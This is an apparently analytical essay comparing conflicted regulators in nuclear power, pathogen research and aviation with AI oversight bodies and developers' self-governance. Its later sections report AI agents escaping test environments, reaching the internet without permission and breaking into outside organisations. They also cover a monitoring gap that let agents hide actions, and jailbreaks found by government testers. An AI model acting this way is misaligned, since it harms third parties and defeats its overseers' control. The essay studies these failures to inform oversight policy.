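In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that can make more fuel than it burns, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public, and the panel wanted more experiments.

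In June, with the application still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August. He wanted to show that private industry was making progress. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, according to a short NRC history of the period. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

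The permit was conditional, and the company still had to answer the safety questions before it could load fuel. But every year of construction makes a refusal harder, because the regulator has to explain why a finished plant should stand idle. The reactor got its licence. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident supports the panel's view that the designers didn't yet know their reactor well enough, but it doesn't confirm the panel's specific worries, because the builders had added the plate late as a safety measure.

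Congress considered separate agencies after this dispute. The staff of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy advised against them, mainly because it would be hard to recruit good people for purely regulatory work. In 1957 Congress instead made the panel's reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked both changes but accepted them because the same bill provided $500 million of government accident insurance for each reactor, which the industry badly wanted.

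### The cooling hearings

In most American reactors, water carries heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes as steam. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay at first produces about 7% of the reactor's full heat, enough to melt the fuel if nothing cools it. An emergency core cooling system pumps in new water to prevent this. The containment building around a small early reactor could probably have held a melted core. By 1967 utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and an AEC task force could no longer promise that their containment buildings would hold a melted core, so safety depended on the emergency water reaching the fuel.

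In late 1970, AEC contractors in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model with an electrically heated core about nine inches high. Most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The AEC rightly pointed out that the model differed from a real reactor, but it had no better experiment to cite. It had been planning a larger test with a real reactor since the early 1960s. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development and also controlled the budget for safety research, gave priority to breeder reactors, and the test fell years behind.

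In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules without holding a hearing. A utility had to show by computer simulation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300°F after a pipe break. Two members of the AEC's regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against relying on such simulations because they thought nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to license reactors on that basis.

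The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the rules in licensing cases. The AEC opened a single national hearing in January 1972 to avoid repeating the argument for every plant. The hearing ran, with breaks, until July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

The most damaging testimony came from people the AEC paid. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge National Laboratory explained that overheated fuel tubes could swell and narrow the cooling-water channels. He named about 30 colleagues who had doubts about the rules. J. Curtis Haire, from the Idaho laboratory, thought that Shaw's division was holding back safety reports to avoid answering questions from the public. Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, later recalled that Congressman Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee had warned him that if he was so concerned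 about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy.

The agency's promotional role had affected the decision well before it reached the commissioners. The office that wanted breeder reactors chose which safety experiments to fund and which results to release, and the regulatory staff had to work with those results. Dozens of reactors were also waiting for licences, and a strict decision would have delayed them all.

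The staff felt this pressure too. In September 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser, suggested that the AEC stop licensing a compact type of containment that uses a pool of water to condense escaping steam. Joseph Hendrie, a senior official on the regulatory side, found the idea attractive but replied that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". The AEC kept licensing it. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 had an early version of this containment, though they went without cooling for far longer than the containment's designers had planned.

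In December 1973 the AEC lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and required more cautious calculations. The critics had won a modest tightening of the rules, but the hearing had badly damaged the AEC's reputation.

### The split of 1974

Some of the AEC's leaders had seen the problem. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the industry that promoting it was not the AEC's job. His successor, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw in May 1973, and he soon left. In September 1974 Carl Hocevar, a respected reactor analyst in Idaho, resigned and publicly accused the AEC of misleading people about safety.

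President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. On 19 January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of civilian reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the development work (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

Congress also wanted to consolidate the government's scattered energy research, which had little to do with conflicts of interest. The U.S. Congress report on the Senate bill lists this as a purpose alongside upgrading nuclear regulation, and a year after the Arab oil embargo, many members cared more about the research. The development agency also received the national laboratories, so the NRC had to buy much of its research from the promoter's laboratories.

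### Japan's agency inside the industry ministry

Japan did not separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion until 2012. From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated reactors from inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. An official could work on promotion for a few years and then move to safety, or the reverse. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office was supposed to check NISA's work.

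On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and a tsunami flooded its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. Parliament set up an independent commission, which held 900 hours of hearings (Nuclear Engineering International, *A manmade accident*). The commission's report, NAIIC (2012), described the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, as regulatory capture. It called the accident "manmade" and the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO (quoted in beSpacific, *Report*).

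The commission found, for example, that NISA had allowed TEPCO to postpone a safety check. Japan adopted stricter earthquake guidelines in September 2006, and NISA asked operators to reassess their existing reactors for both shaking and tsunamis. TEPCO's final report on Fukushima was due in June 2009, but the company quietly moved its own deadline to January 2016. NISA knew that the reactors needed reinforcement but let TEPCO decide when to do it. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had done none of the required reinforcement on units 1 to 3.

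The delay probably mattered more for protection against the tsunami than against the earthquake. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the ground around the reactors was 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked an engineering society to study the question further and built no new defences. They gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. If NISA had enforced the 2009 deadline, it would probably have seen the figure in time to demand at least some cheap measures, such as watertight doors and a spare generator on higher ground.

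NISA was part of a ministry that wanted more nuclear power, which helps to explain why it didn't impose a strict new requirement. Such a requirement would have implied that the existing reactors weren't safe enough. TEPCO feared that this would interrupt their operation and help residents who were suing to close them, and the ministry had much the same reason to avoid it.

### The new authority's refusals

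In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. It is attached to the environment ministry, and parliament must approve the appointment of its five members. It holds its regular meetings in public. As a rule, its staff may not go back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Most of its original staff came from NISA, so little of the change in behaviour can be due to new people.

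The new law let the authority apply new standards to old reactors, a power NISA had lacked. Since July 2013 every reactor has had to pass a fresh review before restarting. In April 2019 several operators asked for more time to build backup control centres for use after a terrorist attack. The authority refused, and Kyushu Electric had to shut down its Sendai 1 reactor in March 2020. From 2021 until December 2023 the authority barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because of security failures.

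In November 2024 the authority rejected a reactor for the first time when it turned down Japan Atomic Power's application to restart Tsuruga 2. The standards forbid important buildings above a fault that could move, and geologists suspected that one ran under the reactor. The company couldn't rule this out, and inspectors had caught it rewriting its drilling records, so the authority could refuse permission without proving that the fault was active. Under NISA, the same uncertainty would have been a reason to ask for another study while the reactor kept running.

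The review of Tsuruga 2 had taken nine years, which is a long time even for a refusal.

### Pathogen research and its main funder

In American research on dangerous pathogens, the agency that promotes the work is its main funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH pays for much of the country's academic work on infectious diseases, and for years it also largely decided which of its projects needed a stricter safety review. The main dispute is over gain-of-function experiments, which give a virus or another microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The experiments can help scientists recognise dangerous wild strains, but an enhanced strain might escape from the laboratory.

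The government paused funding for some of this work in 2014. Two years later, NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, whether the pause applied to its planned experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, and offered to stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH accepted and made the offer a condition of the grant. Some altered viruses later grew far beyond that limit in mice, and NIH and EcoHealth disagreed about whether EcoHealth had reported it promptly. An official audit in 2023 found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively.

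NIH maintains that these viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have started the pandemic, and nobody has shown that its officials accepted the condition to protect the project. Still, the applicant had written the rule for stopping its own experiment, and no outside body had to approve it. A health department panel began reviewing the riskiest proposals in 2017, but it saw only those the funding agency referred, and by 2023 it had received only a few.

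On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a new policy. NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended its support for the rest, according to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*. The order gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

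Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspension covered 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the paused antibody studies had no direct connection with a pathogen. A funder can therefore also be too cautious if its political superiors demand it. NIH's dependence on the president made it hard to resist an overly broad ban, just as its interest in research had made it hard to question a grant.

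The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could cause serious harm to society. An "independent third-party review body" must review work that might have such a result. But the funding agencies set up this body, and it only makes a recommendation; the agency considering the project decides. The body must publish its recommendations each year, so an agency that ignored one would at least risk embarrassment.

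Much still depends on researchers, who first decide whether their own project falls under the policy and sign a statement. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. Anyone who files a false one can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Scientists disagree about the policy's likely effect. Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that it could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage all infectious-disease research. Both outcomes are possible because the policy leaves much to whoever interprets "significant negative societal consequences".

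The Risky Research Review Act would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board whose decisions on federal funding for high-risk research would be binding, according to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* supports the bill because it would move final approval from NIH to outside experts. Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* reports that a Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025.

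The bill has been waiting for a full Senate vote since September 2025 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The executive branch has also moved slowly. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up their review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to laboratories. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, covers notices up to 16 November and includes no such guidance from NIH. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* keeps the suspended projects on hold until NIH has set its own requirements.

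### Whether the double mandate was the cause

A separate regulator might have made some of the same mistakes. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission was outside the industry ministry, yet in the early 1990s it decided that reactors didn't need to be able to withstand a long loss of all electrical power, which is what later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. The commission asked the power companies to draft the explanation for its decision.

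The operator mattered too. The Onagawa plant was nearer to the epicentre than Fukushima and came under the same ministry, but it survived the tsunami because Tohoku Electric had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. Inspectorates with ties to an industry ministry also do not always delay action. The French nuclear inspectorate answered partly to the industry minister until 2006, but after a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in 1999, it had every French nuclear plant reassess its flood defences.

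World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* interprets the parliamentary commission as blaming Japanese culture rather than any one organisation. The new authority has NISA's old staff but has refused things that NISA would probably have allowed, which suggests that culture was not the whole explanation. Separating regulation from promotion explains only part of the change, because the accident also made people more cautious and the new law gave the authority more power.

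Aviation is harder to reconcile with the view that double mandates cause regulation to fail. From 1958 to 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration was legally required to promote air travel as well as keep it safe, and flying became far safer in those years. Air crashes were frequent enough for the agency to learn from them, and they frightened customers away. Reactor meltdowns, by contrast, are so rare that an official promoting nuclear power can spend a whole career without finding out that a decision was wrong.

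Although the AEC promoted nuclear power, it also funded good safety work, including the Idaho experiment that embarrassed it. It started a larger test too, which did not run with a real reactor until 1978, under the NRC. In that test, the emergency water cooled the fuel better than the cautious calculations had predicted. In 1972 the AEC commissioned a study of reactor risk, which concluded that small leaks and human error deserved more attention relative to the large pipe breaks that had dominated the hearings. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak, and operator errors made it worse.

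The Atomic Energy Commission could discover dangers, but it was less willing to publish them. In 1965 its consultants updated an old estimate of the damage from the worst possible reactor accident and got a much higher figure. The commission didn't release the work until 1973.

The best evidence that promotion itself did harm comes from what officials said and wrote at the time. Both Vance and Hendrie knew about the safety question, but Vance justified an unusual permit by the delay to an important programme, and Hendrie cited the survival of nuclear power as his reason to leave a design alone. A double mandate therefore seems a good explanation for why officials postponed hard decisions and kept bad news to themselves. It explains little about dangers that nobody understood at the time, most of which a separate regulator would probably have missed too.

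### AI agencies with two tasks

The founding documents of several AI bodies combine promoting AI with overseeing it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told it to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. He also made it the industry's main point of contact in the government and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These tasks can conflict, because a CAISI report that an American model is dangerous would give a foreign government a good argument for regulating that model.

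In January 2024, the European Commission created the AI Office and put it in charge of enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. In the same decision, the Commission asked the Office to help speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI and to contribute to Europe's competitiveness. An official who has spent two years persuading European companies to adopt AI may hesitate to take away a model they depend on. The Office's slow start doesn't show that officials have hesitated for this reason, since almost any regulator with new powers would begin by asking questions.

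UK AISI has a simpler mandate. The British government founded it in November 2023 to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. But it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants more people and companies to use AI.

While testing is voluntary, CAISI's friendliness to industry may be useful, because developers are more likely to show their models to a body that wants the industry to succeed. CAISI also can't block a release, so wanting to promote the industry can't lead it to approve a model it should block, though it can still influence what CAISI tests and publishes. If Congress made CAISI the reviewer in Third Way's plan, developers would have to submit their models anyway, so the friendliness would no longer help CAISI get access and could make it too lenient.

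The objection the Joint Committee's staff raised in the 1950s also applies to AI, because few people can test a frontier model and most of them work for developers. Congress could keep the testers together in CAISI and have a different body decide on releases, much as the British MPs want to separate UK AISI from a new regulator. The AEC's experience suggests that this wouldn't be enough if the officials promoting AI still controlled the testers' budget. The deciding body would need its own money to order tests and the right to publish the results without the Commerce Department's permission.

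A British AI regulator could acquire a second task even if its own statute gave it only one. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires regulators on a list that ministers control to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth. If ministers added the AI regulator to that list, a developer whose model was refused could argue in court that the regulator had given growth too little weight.

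## Whether developers judge their own products soundly

The officials who put off hard decisions about reactors had not built the reactors, but in American aviation the manufacturer's own employees do most of the safety checking, under a regulator that has the final say. This arrangement has a good record overall, but it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

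Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX and collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the regulator and others. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), their report, describes in detail what Boeing knew about its own product and what it did with that knowledge.

### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

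Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design, the manufacturer must show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA must confirm this. But US law lets the FAA delegate much of this checking to qualified employees of the manufacturer. Boeing paid these employees, whom it called authorised representatives, but they were supposed to act for the FAA when they checked a design.

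The FAA has delegated certification work to manufacturers for more than 50 years, and a scheme created in 2005 gave them more of it. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The manufacturer was meant to handle routine, low-risk items while the FAA's engineers focused on items that were new or critical to safety. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 tasks.

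This division of labour works only if the FAA knows which parts are new and dangerous, and it learns that mostly from the manufacturer.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Software called MCAS corrected this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

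In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to present the MCAS software. According to the minutes, if they stressed that it was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep calling it MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Neither Boeing nor the FAA ever classed MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

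Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

### What Boeing's engineers knew

Some people at Boeing saw the danger years before the crashes. In November 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

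In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could set MCAS off. In 2016 another raised concerns about faulty readings and MCAS activating repeatedly. These faults later brought down both aircraft. Colleagues had dismissed the concerns, which never reached the regulator.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Boeing also never repeated its failure analysis for the more powerful version.

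Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme, later told the committee that when he approved the redesign of MCAS, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had struggled with it. This weakens the usual argument that a developer should decide because it knows its product best. Individual engineers at Boeing knew the product best, but the person who made the decision hadn't heard what they knew.

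Boeing denies that it hid MCAS, pointing out that its staff mentioned the system to the FAA by name over many years and described it as new. The committee accepts that the FAA knew MCAS existed. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups at the FAA, so nobody there could easily see what the system as a whole might do.

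### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 activated the MCAS software after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots, whose manual didn't mention the software, fought to pull the nose up. All 189 people on board died.

The FAA now had the information it had lacked. In December 2018 it estimated that without a fix, the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

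The committee blamed both the FAA and Boeing. It described the FAA as captured by the company it oversaw, and cited cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the Boeing representatives who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure".

Delegation explains why the FAA misunderstood MCAS before the first crash, but not why the MAX was allowed to keep flying afterwards. The FAA made that decision itself, when it already had an alarming estimate of the risk of more crashes.

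### Why delegation survived

The main defence of delegation is that the FAA could not have done the work alone. Daniel Elwell, its acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Regulators in other countries also rely on manufacturers' staff, because the people who designed a system usually understand it better than a visiting official. Flying was also very safe under this arrangement, with one passenger death on American airlines between 2010 and 2018, on roughly 10 million flights a year.

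That record is less reassuring about the newer, broader scheme, which the FAA fully introduced only in 2009, because most of the aircraft flying in those years had been certified earlier. The committee names two models that Boeing developed under the newer scheme, the 787 and the MAX, and the FAA had to ground both.

Still, the argument about staffing is right. A few FAA engineers, rather than 10,000 people, could have caught this fault if Boeing had sent them the redesign and the simulator result.

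Congress largely took this view in December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation, but a manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA individually approves the manufacturer's employees who act for the agency, and supervisors who interfere with them face penalties. Before the FAA delegates a decision that depends on the manufacturer's assumptions about pilot behavior, it must check those assumptions.

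Practice has changed more slowly. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the MAX, and that this process had allowed the misunderstanding. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations, but the inspector general still doubted that the agency could spot the next serious risk at Boeing. The FAA was also short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the new law found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against the FAA's representatives, but that managers could still do so through decisions about pay and layoffs.

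In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA capped Boeing's production. The FAA did the final check of each new MAX itself from 2019 until September 2025, when it let Boeing do part of this work again. Earlier in 2025, it had given Boeing another three years of authority to do certification work on its behalf, so the system that certified the MAX remains in place, with stricter rules on what Boeing must report.

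### Anthropic's pledge to pause

An American AI developer assesses its own product and then approves it, as if Boeing had done all 91 tasks and signed the certificate itself. The developer's own policy is the main restraint on it, apart from the threat of lawsuits and government orders.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in a new version, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

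There is a reasonable case for the change. A pause by one company, like a refusal by one country, may only delay a dangerous model until a competitor builds it. A promise the company no longer expects to keep is also worse than no promise, because governments and customers may rely on it.

But a promise to pause matters mainly when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing. The new terms let Anthropic continue when the race is close, which is when any company has the strongest reason to convince itself that its safeguards are good enough. Boeing was also in a close race when it developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and the committee traced much of the pressure on costs and deadlines to that competition.

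Anthropic, like OpenAI, can change its policy without outside approval. A regulator could have asked what new evidence since 2023 showed that training without adequate safeguards was an acceptable risk. The reasons above are about competitors, whose actions don't make a model any safer.

### When AI developers stopped

The news site Transformer titled its report on Anthropic's decision *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Within about six months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both voluntarily paused some of their work after models being tested broke into the systems of real organisations.

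OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the worst case. The company's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed this within days. But the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp how serious the earlier signs were. They made repairs, and the company restarted its tests. From 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

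Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July. The company linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July. The agents had also reached four other outside services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed the problem quickly once it understood what had happened, but reaching that understanding took eight weeks. At both OpenAI and Boeing, somebody had noticed a warning sign, and the people who decided whether to go on didn't know about it or didn't see what it meant. Boeing had a financial motive to play the problem down, whereas OpenAI describes a failure of communication. But that is OpenAI's own account, and the early part of the MAX case also looked like a failure of communication until Congress obtained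 Boeing's emails.

Anthropic disclosed three break-ins of its own on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and a fourth in September. The first three happened during badly configured tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The timing of the July disclosure suggests that Anthropic went through its old tests because of what had happened to OpenAI. If so, openness had a real benefit, because one developer's disclosure exposed a problem at another. It also means that Anthropic might otherwise have found the break-ins much later.

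Both companies then stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also stopped its strongest models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet in its research systems, then let the work resume case by case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the stricter rules caused significant costs and delays, and that the new monitoring needs about 20% more computing power for the work it covers.

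The new controls didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the run and by 25 September had announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Around the same time it disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, the Associated Press reported.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the improved test environments. Some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. OpenAI told the public about the restart on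 23 October, three weeks later.

The table sets these events beside the MAX.

| Event | Who discovered the problem | How long disclosure took | Who decided to stop | Who decided to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | A Boeing test pilot, in 2012 | Almost seven years for the test result to become public | The FAA, after the second crash | The FAA, after 20 months |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 5 days for Hugging Face, 10 for OpenAI; 8 weeks from OpenAI's first warning sign | OpenAI | OpenAI, in stages up to 28 August |
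| Anthropic models break into three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic, by its own account | Three to four months for the earliest case | Anthropic | Anthropic, after several weeks |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet, September 2026 | OpenAI | 5 days at most | OpenAI | OpenAI, after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra strays outside its instructions in tests | OpenAI | Press reports on 28 September, before any release | OpenAI, which shelved the October release | Left to OpenAI |

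### Too late, or soon enough

OpenAI became faster at responding to problems. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first warning sign in May and the alarm in July, but the September pause began on the day of the escape. So voluntary restraint seems to work reasonably well once people with the authority to stop can see that something has gone wrong.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is even better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned product before anyone outside the company had used it. A developer that cared only about sales could have called the model's straying a minor defect and promised an update. OpenAI did have other motives, since it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell and another public failure so soon after the September escape would have been very damaging. But it still held the product back, even if it did so to protect its reputation.

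The MAX is a warning against relying on this. The harm was obvious after the Lion Air crash, yet neither Boeing nor the FAA stopped the flights. Three months later Boeing still maintained that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were valid. Stopping would have meant withdrawing its best-selling aircraft from airlines worldwide. The AI companies gave up much less by pausing. Their pauses interrupted research and testing for a few weeks, and Fortune noted that OpenAI's work on products for customers continued. None of the pauses in the table required a developer to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

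For some dangers, visible harm also comes too late to serve as a warning. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a limited amount of private data, so OpenAI could learn from it after tolerable harm, most of it to somebody else. If the first visible sign of a mistake were an engineered epidemic, a prompt pause afterwards would do little good. For such capabilities, a developer has to stop on the basis of an ambiguous test, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls on Astra in August. That is one encouraging case, and it delayed OpenAI by weeks.

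It is also hard to know how typical these cases are. The public can see the incidents that developers disclosed or victims noticed, but not the times when an employee raised a concern and a manager carried on anyway. Boeing's public record looked excellent in September 2018. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the incidents that made headlines were a small part of the total. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for the others and telling the organisations.

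The record suggests that developers stop too late when the warning is weak or stopping is expensive, and fairly promptly when the harm is plain and the pause is short. The failure to act on weak warnings is mostly a problem of information, and the American aviation law of 2020 shows one way to address it. The law could require AI developers to report early signs as well as the break-in. The team that noticed forbidden internet access in May would then have had to tell someone outside the company, who might have asked why the tests were still running. That person might also have missed the significance, but would have had six weeks to see it before the attack.

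The developer should keep the power to stop, even if somebody else has it too, because only its staff can act within minutes. Resuming, by contrast, is rarely urgent for anyone except the company, and the losses from waiting weigh most heavily on the people deciding at that point. On 1 October, OpenAI judged for itself that its repairs were good enough. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

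The FAA decided when the MAX could fly again, and it took 20 months instead of 11 days. Boeing still improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which were part of the testing for the aircraft's return, according to an investigation by Senate Commerce Committee staff. A body that decides when an AI developer may resume would have to run its own tests, with people the developer hasn't coached.

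## Whether outsiders can know enough to decide

A body that decides when a developer may release a model or resume training will know less about the model than the people who built it. If the gap is wide, the body can either believe the developer, which in practice leaves the developer in charge, or refuse without being able to say what is wrong, which will stop safe models as well as dangerous ones. The American consultants on atomic energy in 1946 expected every outside inspectorate to face this choice, because inspectors who don't do the work fall behind the people who do.

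But a control body doesn't need to know everything. With the 737 MAX, two more facts from Boeing would probably have been enough for the regulator. An outside tester who sees models from several companies may also notice a pattern that no single developer can. The body needs enough for the decision in front of it, which for a frontier model means six things:

- The model itself, in the version that the developer plans to use or sell.
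- A version without safeguards. If a model refuses to write attack code, testers have to know whether it can't or merely won't, because a jailbreak can get round a refusal.
- Internal records, such as logs, the model's written reasoning and reports of earlier incidents. Nobody can tell from a finished model that it reached the internet during training.
- Computing power, to run the model thousands of times and analyse what it did.
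- Time, since some dangerous behaviour is rare or appears only in long tasks.
- Staff who can tell a real danger from a quirk of the test.

### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders with good access do find flaws that the developers missed. In July 2025 CAISI discovered two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the customer. CAISI combined ordinary hacking with an attack on the model itself to get past other protections that had seemed to make the flaws harmless. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an intruder take over the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

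That summer, UK AISI attacked the safeguards that keep OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave UK AISI models with the safeguards removed, unreleased versions of the filters, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Without that access, its testers would have had to guess why an attack had failed.

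By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A developer could have truthfully reported this improvement without disclosing that the better safeguards had also failed.

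According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in 2026 OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately to officials.

Most of these successes involved finding holes in safeguards, and one working attack proves that a hole exists. A regulator approving a release needs to know that no serious hole remains, which is much harder to establish because a team that finds nothing may have run out of time.

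### Six days at OpenAI

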